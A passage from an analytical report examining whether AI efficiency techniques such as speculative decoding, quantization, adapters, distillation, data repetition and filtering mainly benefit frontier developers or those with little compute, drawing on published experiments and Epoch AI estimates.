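Iso and colleagues used speculative decoding to generate attempts 1.8 times faster with an 8-billion-parameter model. Generation had taken 66 percent of the time, so the whole training step became 1.41 times faster, with no visible change in how well the model learned. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) reports that making generation about twice as fast made large runs 1.7 times faster overall. By the formula, generation must have taken about four fifths of the time.

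These gains probably arise because attempts vary greatly in length. Developers generate them in large batches, where speculative decoding should help least, but the last attempts to finish run in small batches. The gains depend on the setup. *Online Draft Co-Training for Speculative Decoding in Large-Scale, Long-Context RL Post-Training* reports overall speedups of 1.19 to 1.88 times, with lower ones for large mixture-of-experts models because checking several tokens at once requires reading the weights of more experts. Iso and colleagues got a speedup of only 1.24 times when generation and training ran at the same time, since the overlap had already hidden much of the delay. Their projected speedup of 2.5 times for a model with 235 billion parameters comes from a simulator, and they present it as an estimate of the potential gain.

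A reviewer who relied on the "inference" label would miss all of this. A regulator who counted FLOP would miss it too, because speculative decoding does extra arithmetic to save time.

### Trading training for inference

Developers can also replace training with inference. Reinforcement learning teaches models to use longer chains of reasoning, so a model can often do better on a hard problem by generating more tokens. In a hypothetical case, a developer could reach the same accuracy either with $10 million of further training or with longer reasoning that adds 10 cents to the cost of each answer. Training is cheaper if the developer expects more than 100 million answers. A company with a billion users would pass that number quickly, but a research group probably never would.

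If an inference technique halves the extra cost per answer, the break-even point rises to 200 million answers, so longer reasoning becomes the cheaper choice for more developers. It especially suits developers with little compute, because they can pay for it one answer at a time. But a frontier developer can apply longer reasoning to a stronger model and can afford much more of it, so cheaper inference may also raise the highest performance anyone can reach.

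How much this matters depends partly on whether inference costs last. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that they will, because reinforcement learning improves models mainly by making longer outputs useful, and someone has to pay for those outputs each time the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes his evidence, two graphs that OpenAI published for its o1 model. On a mathematics exam, using a hundred times as much inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using a hundred times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

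Epoch AI answers that this estimate relies on a few points from graphs with no numbers on the compute axis, and that a better learning algorithm more than doubled the slope in smaller experiments. Those are good reasons not to trust the figure of 10,000. Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. For example, reaching about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, became about three times cheaper between April and December 2025, or about fivefold a year. Epoch AI concedes that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend because they overstate the ability of distilled models.

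The two positions are largely compatible, because Ord is concerned with the newest models, whose developers keep finding uses for longer reasoning, while Epoch AI is concerned with abilities that already exist. Under Epoch AI's range, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years. That decline matters to people who fear proliferation, because an inference technique that speeds it up would make a dangerous ability affordable to more people. Ord's point matters more to people who don't want frontier progress to speed up. If the best results need a great deal of inference, cheaper inference directly helps whoever is trying to get them.

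Frontier developers would probably use an inference saving, because demand for tokens appears to be growing faster than the capacity to generate them. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity is growing 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold, though it considers the demand figures highly uncertain. A company short of chips could use the saving to serve more customers, allow longer reasoning or free some chips for research.

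### What the label can tell a reviewer

The rule is more reliable for training techniques than for inference techniques. A technique that speeds up only pretraining doesn't directly help people who never train a model, although they may later download a better one. Frontier and compute-poor developers both train models, so which group the technique favors depends on how its gain changes with scale.

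Knowing that a technique applies to inference is a poor guide to whether it favors small or frontier models. Beam's developers used grouped-query attention, FlashAttention and speculative decoding in a model that took thousands of chips to train. Before concluding that an inference technique favors lone users, a reviewer should ask for its gain in a complete reinforcement-learning run, and with one request, a few dozen and several hundred, for both short and long conversations. The tests need software good enough for a large service, or they may repeat the vLLM result that Meta later improved on. If the technique helps one user but fails in large batches and in reinforcement learning, there is a good case that it favors people who run models on their own machines.

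## Techniques for running models on local machines

A gaming graphics card has 24 or 32 GB of memory, while the largest open-weight models need hundreds. Much research on local AI is therefore about shrinking models, either by storing each weight in fewer bits or by training a small model to imitate a large one. As with pruning, frontier developers can use the same methods on their own models. The people who develop these methods may still assume that they favor small models, because a data center can add more chips instead.

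### Quantization and memory

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, usually after training. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) describes the steps that quantization methods have in common. The software splits the weights into groups, typically of 128, and gives each group a scale factor. It divides each weight by its group's scale factor and rounds the result to an integer. When the model runs, it multiplies the integer by the scale factor to recover roughly the original weight.

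Four bits can represent 16 integers, for example −8 to 7. Suppose a group of four weights, 0.42, −0.91, 0.07 and 0.28, has a scale factor of 0.13. Dividing each weight by the scale factor and rounding gives 3, −7, 1 and 2, and multiplying back gives 0.39, −0.91, 0.13 and 0.26. No weight is off by more than half the scale factor. If the second weight were −3.5, the scale factor would have to be 0.5, and the other three weights would come back as 0.5, 0 and 0.5. An outlier can therefore make the rest of its group less accurate. Smaller groups limit how many weights an outlier affects, and many methods handle outliers separately. Newer methods such as GPTQ also run sample text through the model and choose rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible.

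The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each and 35 GB at 4 bits. A 16-bit scale factor for every 128 weights adds about 1 GB. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), 4-bit weights cut the peak memory of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 148 to 54 GB, and its accuracy fell from 95.3 to 92.1 percent. The 8-bit version scored only 65.1 percent. Since the 4-bit version did better, that 8-bit scheme was probably a poor fit for the model. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) cites over 500,000 tests of Llama models in which 8-bit versions lost at most a few percent.

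Even 35 GB is too much for a gaming card such as the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. Epoch AI calculated the largest model that fits on this card. The key-value cache for an 8,000-token conversation takes about 7 GB, and the software takes another 2 GB. At 0.54 bytes per parameter, typical for 4-bit models, the remaining 23 GB or so can hold about 40 billion parameters. The same calculation gives a limit of only about 11 billion for a 16-bit model. A reasoning model that writes 20,000 tokens needs a larger cache, which lowers the 4-bit limit to about 25 billion.

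Ackerman (2026) notes in *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* that the best versions of some new desktop computers built for local AI have 128 GB of memory. They can hold a 4-bit model with 70 billion parameters, but not Amazon's open-weight Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion parameters and would need 138 GB even if quantized to one bit per weight, the lowest possible.

### Larger models lose less

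Several recent experiments applied the same quantization to models of different sizes. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested very small models on multiple-choice questions. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods, including GPTQ and AWQ, by their average results on six reasoning tests. *ThinkBit* (2026) retrained models to work with 2-bit weights and tested them on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition.

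| Experiment | Bits | Points lost by the smaller model | Points lost by the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bits or permutations?* | 4 | 14.3 (0.6 billion parameters) | 5.6 (1.7 billion) |
| Lian and colleagues, GPTQ | 3 | 5.4 (4 billion) | 0.1 (30 billion) |
| Lian and colleagues, AWQ | 3 | 26.8 (4 billion) | 6.4 (30 billion) |
| *ThinkBit* | 2 | 29.1 (1.7 billion) | 15.9 (14 billion) |

Size isn't the only thing that affects how many points a model loses. A 14-billion-parameter model from a different family lost 9.7 points with 3-bit GPTQ, more than the 4-billion-parameter model in the table. Lian and colleagues used at most 100 questions per test, so differences of a point or two mean little. Still, the smaller model lost more in all four comparisons within a family, and most of the differences were large.

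Quantization can also make a model write more. With 3-bit AWQ, the 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning became almost four times as long, while the 30-billion-parameter model's grew by a third. Although 4-bit software typically produces each token 1.2 to 1.4 times faster, the smaller model took 292 seconds to finish one test at 4 bits, compared with 285 seconds at 16 bits.

If we judge by accuracy at a given number of bits, quantization favors large models. But someone with a small machine usually chooses between a large model at few bits and a small model at many. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) made this comparison on a 24 GB card. A 9-billion-parameter model needed about 6.5 GB at 4 bits and solved 80.0 percent of the tasks, compared with 81.3 percent at 16 bits. The 4-bit version used less memory, ran faster and was more accurate than a 4-billion-parameter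 model at 16 bits. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) found a similar advantage for larger quantized models when models could try each problem 50 times. Ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit quantization changed the share of problems solved by at most 3.1 percentage points, whereas switching to a smaller model could make some problems impossible to solve.

A new quantization method can favor small models even if quantization in general does not, because the new method is compared with the best existing one. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, ThinkBit's 2-bit model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 73.0, while the smallest 2-bit version that others had published scored 1.0. With 14 billion parameters, the scores were 94.8 and 85.2. The larger model gained less because its older version was already usable.

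### Long training and fragile weights

Developers often train small models on much more text per parameter than the Chinchilla study recommends, since the extra training is cheap compared with running the model many times. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022 and had reached 20 times the Chinchilla ratio by August 2025. Two papers from 2024 suggested that this would make models harder to quantize. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) found that with enough training text, further pretraining could make the quantized model worse. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) quantized more than 1,500 checkpoints of models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

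Δ = 0.017 × D^0.525 / (N^0.226 × P^5.50)

Here Δ is the loss that quantization adds, D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters, and P is the number of bits per weight. Ten times as many training tokens multiplies Δ by 3.4, while ten times as many parameters reduces it by about 40 percent.

Quantization therefore damages larger models less if all models train on the same amount of text. If text grows in proportion to parameters, however, the formula predicts that the damage doubles with each tenfold increase in size. The paper estimates that 4-bit quantization adds 0.2 to the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model after 4.5 trillion training tokens, or about 640 per parameter. It estimates the same damage to a 405-billion-parameter model after 48 trillion tokens, or only about 120 per parameter.

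Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training*, found a different pattern across 268 runs in which models trained with the rounding already in place and could adapt to it. The damage from 4-bit weights was proportional to D^0.161 / N^0.359, where D is the amount of training text and N is the number of parameters. Even when text grows in proportion to parameters, this damage falls by more than a third with each tenfold increase in size. So quantization may favor small or large models depending on whether developers apply it during training or afterward. But Chen and colleagues fitted the formula to models with at most 595 million parameters and checked it at 973 million, so applying it to frontier models is a very long extrapolation.

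Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues think quantization error rises mostly because developers lower the learning rate toward the end of training, not because they train on more tokens. Earlier researchers had not separated the two effects. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, quantization error stayed fairly flat through about 11 trillion tokens and then jumped when the learning rate fell. The team also trained a 160-million-parameter model several times, on 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, and the error after the learning rate fell was about the same each time. Higher learning rates reduced the error, as did averaging several saved copies of a model.

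This is a better explanation of the damage from quantizing after training, because it comes from controlled experiments that varied the training schedule and the amount of text separately, although those experiments used tiny models. It also means that a developer can choose a schedule that makes a model easier to quantize. People who download the model can't change the schedule it was trained with.

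### Adapters

Fine-tuning a model takes much more memory than running it. Ordinary fine-tuning with AdamW stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight, and a common setup needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the adapter can be the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix. Training then needs gradients and running averages for only about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA, the quantized form, also stores the original weights in 4 bits each. An 8-billion-parameter model then takes about 4 GB plus working memory, so its owner can fine-tune it on a gaming graphics card.

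Adapters help people whose machines have little memory more than they help frontier developers, who have the hardware to update every weight. But adapters also let a company serve many customers from one copy of a model in memory, with a different adapter for each customer.

### Distillation

In distillation, a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a stronger model (the teacher). The student can learn to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token or just to reproduce its text. The teacher supplies answers that the student couldn't have found alone, which spares the student's developer much of the work of discovering them. A student gains little from a teacher no better than itself, so distillation mainly helps weaker models catch up to stronger ones.

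DeepSeek used outputs of DeepSeek-R1 to train students based on Qwen2.5, a family of smaller open-weight models. Epoch AI lists the results:

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| 32-billion-parameter student | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| 14-billion-parameter student | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter student | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
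| 1.5-billion-parameter student | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student got little more than a third of the teacher's score on AIME. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, it scored only about 9 points above guessing. A reviewer who looked only at MATH, a set of competition problems easier than AIME, might conclude that distillation works almost as well in tiny models as in large ones.

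The saving in compute is equally uneven. Epoch AI found that distillation replaced several times as much pretraining compute on GPQA and orders of magnitude more on MATH. As evidence on broader abilities, it cites Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, though distillation was only part of its training. It also cites OpenAI's mini models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than their teachers. In blind comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. Epoch AI tentatively infers from these cases that distillation saves several-fold overall. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities, and it notes that mini models often recall facts less well.

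In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes proposes that distillation is also the main reason the inference price for a given quality of output has fallen about threefold a year. As the largest models improve, the small models distilled from them improve too, and reach levels that once required a much bigger model. He has not measured distillation's share of the fall. His proposal is plausible partly because quantization can't sustain such a trend indefinitely: going from 16 bits to one saves at most a factor of 16, and only once. If he is right, slower progress at the frontier would eventually slow the improvement of local models too.

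Compute-poor developers also need access to the teacher model. In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from the outputs of its Claude models. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, while distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes only about 4 billion. Frontier developers could respond by keeping their strongest models to themselves or selected customers. They could still distill those models into their own cheaper products, so a better distillation method could help them most. Open-weight teachers would remain available to everyone, but they are weaker.

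### How far local models trail the frontier

The latest estimate for consumer hardware, published by Epoch AI in August 2025, is that models that fit on one top gaming card match the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch fitted trend lines to the best scores of each group and measured the average time gap between them. The gap was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (which combines several benchmarks), just over 7 months on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, and 12.4 months on LM Arena (where people vote for the better of two answers).

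The real lag may be longer. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimize small models for particular benchmarks. It also assumed 4-bit weights when calculating which models fit, but took the scores from leaderboards and developers' reports, which presumably describe mostly unquantized models.

More recent estimates cover open-weight models of any size, including those far too large for a gaming card. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a proprietary model had first reached 93 days earlier. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May 2026. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train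 on.

A model that fits on a gaming card is at least as far behind the frontier as the best open-weight model of any size. So if the private benchmarks are a better guide to real ability, models on local machines probably lag by closer to a year than six months.

### The same methods in data centers

Quantization to 4 bits lets a company run a 70-billion-parameter model on one data-center chip with 80 GB of memory instead of two. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* points out that using one chip also eliminates communication between chips, which can save more time than the quantization itself. Lian and colleagues describe low-bit quantization as "a practical default for serving large models". Frontier developers also benefit because their models are larger, and larger models lose less accuracy when quantized.

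The kind of quantization affects who benefits. If only the weights are stored in 4 bits, the chip reads them faster but still does its arithmetic in 16 bits. This speeds up generation most for a lone user, because memory limits small batches more than large ones, though a large service can also use the freed memory to hold more conversations. If the numbers passed between layers are also in 4 bits, suitable chips can multiply in 4 bits, which speeds up work limited by arithmetic, such as reading long prompts. Outliers make these numbers harder to quantize. Chen and colleagues found that one layer's inputs caused most of the difficulty, and that keeping those inputs at 8 bits removed much of the error. This fix would help a busy data center more than someone chatting on a laptop.

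A researcher who wants to avoid helping the frontier can't choose a method just because it makes local use possible. A company with plenty of memory may have little interest in a method that fits a model onto a gaming card at a large loss of accuracy. A nearly lossless method appeals to both local users and the company, and may save the company far more money.

### Privacy, independence and misuse

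Running a model locally has benefits even when the technique also helps large companies. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to a provider. A provider can't withdraw a local model or quietly degrade its answers, as the Anthropic policy Konwinski criticized would have allowed. The owner pays no subscription, though Ackerman notes that coming close to frontier models takes a lot of very expensive memory.

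Running models locally also removes safeguards. A provider can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but not once someone has a copy of the weights. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's tendency to refuse, and adapters greatly reduce the computing resources it requires. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) concludes that new frontier capabilities will probably be "widely available and unrestricted" in less than a year, which leaves regulators fewer options.

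In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. GLM 5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of cyber capabilities.

At that price, an attacker could rent chips and wouldn't need a model that fits on a laptop. A technique for local use may therefore add little to the danger already created by releasing the weights. The technique matters more if it lets people run a dangerous model privately on hardware they already own, where no rental company can cut them off. A reviewer worried about misuse should ask which open-weight models would newly fit on common machines, and what they can do that models already running on those machines can't.

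## Techniques that get more from limited data

A technique that reaches the same performance with less text could help both a hospital with a small archive of patient notes and a company that has trained on most of the public web, since neither can easily get more of the text it needs. But many of these techniques use extra compute to save data, so they would be a poor fit for a small developer with plenty of free text and little compute.

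### When text runs short

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so a run of C FLOP at r tokens per parameter uses about √(rC/6) tokens. The Chinchilla study's ratio is about 20, but many developers use much higher ratios. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) uses 600, following DeepSeek-V4.

| Training compute | Tokens used at 20 per parameter | Tokens used at 600 per parameter |
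|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 0.6 trillion | 3 trillion |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6 trillion | 32 trillion |
| 10^26 FLOP | 18 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 58 trillion | 320 trillion |
| 2 × 10^28 FLOP | 260 trillion | 1,400 trillion |

DCLM-Baseline, a free and heavily filtered collection of web text, has about 3.8 trillion tokens, which is enough for the smallest run at either ratio.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that the public web and similar sources hold about 300 trillion usable tokens of human text, after adjusting for quality and useful repetition. Their organization, Epoch AI, gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens. They expected language models to use all of this text between 2026 and 2032, or earlier if developers trained on many tokens per parameter. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still uses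 that date range.

A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates that the largest models of 2026 have enough data, but that a model trained with 2 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028 would need 4.5 times as much data as it would have. The estimate assumes that the largest 2026 models took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took no more than 10^26 FLOP suggests that the shortage could come later, at least for some companies.

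*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by only 3 percent a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold, which doubles the text a run can use. Some of that web text is AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained such text in August 2026. Developers working in languages other than English have less text to start with. Chinese, for example, makes up only 1.3 percent of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026).

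Synthetic data (text written by a model) may fill part of the gap. Stanford HAI finds no definitive evidence that it can fully replace human text in pretraining. Mixing the two sometimes makes training 5 to 10 times faster, but doesn't produce a better final model than human text alone. The evidence is more favorable for later stages of training, including reinforcement learning, where a developer needs problems and a way to check answers rather than more web pages.

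Both approaches turn compute into training data. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so a developer whose model generates its own training text uses about a third more compute per token, and far more if a larger model generates it. Good problems and graders are also expensive. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments for reinforcement learning. A developer with little compute benefits more from a published synthetic dataset than from a published method for generating one.

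### What another pass is worth

The simplest way to stretch a limited corpus is to train on it more than once. In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for how much the repeats are worth:

D' = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D' is the equivalent amount of fresh text. R* is a fitted constant, about 15.4, that sets how quickly repeats lose value. Four passes are as useful as one pass over about 3.7 times as much fresh text, and sixteen are as useful as one pass over about 10.6 times as much. The sixteenth pass adds only 39 percent as much as the first, and the total can't exceed 16.4 times the unique text, however many passes are made.

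The formula is a good guide for a few passes but not for dozens, because it implies that another pass can never hurt. Kim and colleagues found that when they repeated 200 million tokens too many times, their models overfit, fitting the training text better while getting worse on new text. Muennighoff and colleagues knew about this and left most of the overfitted runs out of their fit. The best number of passes also seems to fall as models grow. With settings tuned for each size, Kim and colleagues got the best results with 16 passes for models of 150 million and 300 million parameters, and with 8 passes for models of 600 million and 1.4 billion.

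Anyone assessing a data-saving technique should compare it with training for several passes over the same text. If a paper compares its method with a single pass, much of the reported saving may be achievable just by repeating the text, which takes no more compute than training on the same amount of fresh text.

### Spending compute to save data

Kim and colleagues asked how well a developer could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited compute. They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, the best loss was 3.75, and making the model larger eventually raised the loss, even after they tuned the number of passes over the text.

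The first remedy was much stronger weight decay, which discourages the model from memorizing. The best setting for the larger models was about 30 times the usual one. Loss then kept falling as the models grew, following 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The second remedy was to average the predictions of an ensemble, a group of separately trained models. This may work because a single model tends to rely on one of several useful patterns in the text, and different models pick up different ones.

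The table shows how much more data the ordinary recipe would need to match each result. The compute figures are based on the 6-FLOP rule and the number of passes, which Kim and colleagues generally doubled for ensembles.

| Recipe | Data saved | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters, strong weight decay | 2.09-fold | 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP |
| The same recipe with an infinitely large model (extrapolated) | 2.29-fold | unlimited |
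| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75-fold | 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP |
| Infinitely many, infinitely large models (extrapolated) | 5.17-fold | unlimited |

Going from one model to five took ten times the compute and increased the data saving by a factor of 1.8. With the same 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, a developer with enough text could train a 1-billion-parameter model on about 22 billion fresh tokens, more than 100 times as many as the ensemble used. That model would almost certainly be much better, so the ensemble makes sense only for someone who can't get that much text.

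The savings were similar at up to 1.6 billion tokens, and fitted curves suggest they would persist with more. But a frontier run uses at least ten thousand times as much text, so the size of the saving there is a guess. Running the finished model need not take more compute. Kim and colleagues distilled eight 300-million-parameter models into a single model of that size and kept 83 percent of the ensemble's improvement, but the developer still has to train all eight first.

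They also tested a case closer to a specialist's by continuing to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, while a model trained on all 73 billion available tokens with another team's settings scored 39.2. Part of this large saving in data came from better settings, since smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5. A small organization could still manage the compute. If each of the eight models makes four passes over the 4 billion tokens, the ensemble takes less than twice the compute of the single run on 73 billion.

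Diffusion language models get more from a corpus by changing the training task. A common version hides tokens at random positions and learns to fill them in, whereas an ordinary model always predicts the next token. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model can keep learning from repeated text, though the extra passes also take more compute. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes these models as one response to the shortage of text. It notes that some other changes to the task, such as predicting tokens in varying orders or in both directions, have not caught on in general-purpose pretraining. Developers with plenty of fresh text had little reason to spend extra compute on them, but that may change as fresh text becomes scarce.

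Other researchers create new text from existing text. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes generators that rewrite a fixed human corpus and are rewarded for text that is still useful to the model being trained. This too requires compute to generate the text as well as to train the model.

### A method that halves the data at four times the compute

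Suppose a new method needs half as many unique tokens as the best existing method, but four times the compute, to reach the same performance. The existing method already repeats text as often as is useful, so the new method saves data beyond what repetition saves.

A hospital wants to adapt an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters to its own patient notes. The existing method would need four passes over 4 billion tokens, or about 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, but the hospital has only 2 billion tokens. On H100 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed and rented for $2.50 an hour, the existing method would cost about $1,300 if the hospital had enough notes. The new method costs about $5,400 and works with the notes it has. The extra money is well spent because the hospital can't quickly get another 2 billion tokens of its own records at any price.

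A university group with 10^23 FLOP wants to train a general English model from scratch. DCLM-Baseline already has more text than the group can use, so saving data doesn't help. If the group used the method, it would get a model it could have trained with a quarter of the compute, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 0.25.

A frontier developer has enough text, counting useful repeats, for a training run of C FLOP at its usual ratio of tokens to parameters. Training on twice that text would normally also mean doubling the parameters, which would take 4C. The new method gives the benefit of twice the text without needing any more of it, but takes four times as much compute, or 16C. So the developer can use the method fully only once it has 16 times the compute at which its text ran out. If its compute grows fourfold a year, that happens two years after the text runs out. It may be able to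 use the method partially before then, for text that is especially scarce, such as advanced mathematics.

The method therefore helps the smallest and largest users but not the university group in between. Whether it favors small developers overall depends on how many of them resemble the hospital. The ensemble result suggests that real methods may need even more compute for the data they save, since Kim and colleagues used ten times the compute to reduce the data requirement by just under half. Strong weight decay offers a better tradeoff and could help even a developer with modest resources that has to repeat its training text.

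### Filtering makes the opposite trade

A filter discards text so that the developer trains only on the better part. This saves compute but leaves less data, so it works well when there is more text than the developer can use. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same web datasets.

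In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured the combined effect of better data collection and filtering. They trained models on combinations of public training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10^19 FLOP. The newer datasets improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold. They judged the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, partly because loss isn't comparable when the training data changes.

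Mohri and colleagues tested whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. They sampled 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept 50.4 percent of the tokens, and the strictest, the full DCLM-Baseline procedure, kept 2.1 percent. They trained models of different sizes for many passes over each version and tested them all on the same three collections of cleaner text.

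The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute but the best at high compute. For a model with 15 million parameters, it showed no sign of ever overtaking four of the five filtered versions, but for models with 330 million parameters or more, it eventually overtook all five. Mohri and colleagues also added web documents with their words in random order. After about 11 billion training tokens, the 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these additions than without them. A shuffled sentence still shows that "France" and "Paris" occur together. The researchers suggest that a large enough model can handle bad text in parts of the network that don't interfere with what it learns from good text.

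They expect otherwise normal text that contains false statements to remain harmful, but they found little of it. In a small check of web pages related to exam questions, at least ten times as many pages supported the correct answer as contradicted it.

Filtering stays useful for longer on a larger pool because more text is left after filtering. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text beat text filtered by RefinedWeb, which keeps 13 percent, after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, but only after about ten passes over a pool of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extend this pattern to all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl collection and predict that unfiltered text will overtake filtered text at around 10^30 FLOP. On the 10-billion-token pool, this happened at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so the prediction extrapolates by more than nine orders of magnitude. Two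 ways of fitting the curve agree, but they rely on the same experiments.

Even if the prediction is right, frontier developers still have reason to filter, because training compute growing fourfold a year from 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would take nearly five years to reach 10^30. Strict filters should lose their value sooner. At 600 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^26 FLOP would make about 26 passes over the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, far more than seems useful, whereas a run of 10^23 FLOP would not finish one. A strict filter can therefore favor developers with little compute today, while a loose one still helps frontier developers.

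Earlier work also suggested that the best filter depends on compute. In 2021 Leo Gao reported in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* that aggressive filtering could make a model worse on many tasks. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues warned that heavily filtered datasets would become too small as compute budgets grew. At low compute, repeating good text could still beat using more text of lower quality in their experiments.

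The responses to Mohri and colleagues mostly accept this direction. Patel and Han suspect that the data improvements they measured matter less for larger models, which have capacity to spare for poor text. Forethought cites filtering as a possible exception to the pattern that gains grow with compute. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) provides some contrary evidence, reporting that filters ranked in the same order in runs of 42.8 billion tokens and in larger runs. But a stable ranking among filters doesn't show that any filter will keep beating unfiltered text once developers have to repeat data.

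Current practice is somewhere between the extremes. Beam's developers still filtered their web text, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* says that standard thresholds removed a lot of good technical material. The developers instead used separate filters for mathematics, code, science and other text. Mohri and colleagues tested only dense Transformers without later training stages, so their results may not fully apply to a mixture-of-experts model like Beam. A filter with an adjustable threshold can remain useful as compute grows, because a frontier developer can keep more text.

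### Which resource is scarce for whom

A reviewer needs to know which resource each side lacks now and which it will lack in two years, because a published method stays available. The table gives a rough answer for four kinds of developer.

| Developer | Scarce now | Probably scarce in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | compute, and some kinds of text | text and compute |
| Compute-poor developer training a general English model | compute | compute |
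| Specialist with a small private corpus | text | text |
| Compute-poor developer in a language with little text | both | both |

The second row is the least certain because "compute-poor" covers everyone from a university group to a company with a tenth of the frontier's compute. At the same ratio of tokens to parameters, that company uses about a third as much text as the frontier. If everyone's compute grows fourfold a year and everyone draws on the same stock of text, the company runs out of new text about 20 months after the frontier does. A data-saving technique would then help the frontier first and its closest followers soon afterward, while the university group might never need it.

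Some developers have access to more text than others, however. Stanford HAI notes that Amazon licensed text from the New York Times in 2025, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that paid expert data helps the companies that own it. A frontier developer that can buy text may run short later than the public estimates imply, and a smaller competitor may run short earlier. The most useful figures for a technique are how many unique tokens it saves compared with a well-tuned recipe that already repeats its text, and how much extra compute it needs. A technique that saves data with little extra compute can help a specialist today, but if it needs ten times the compute, its main users are likely to be companies that have run out of text and still have spare chips.

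## How cheaper small experiments help frontier developers

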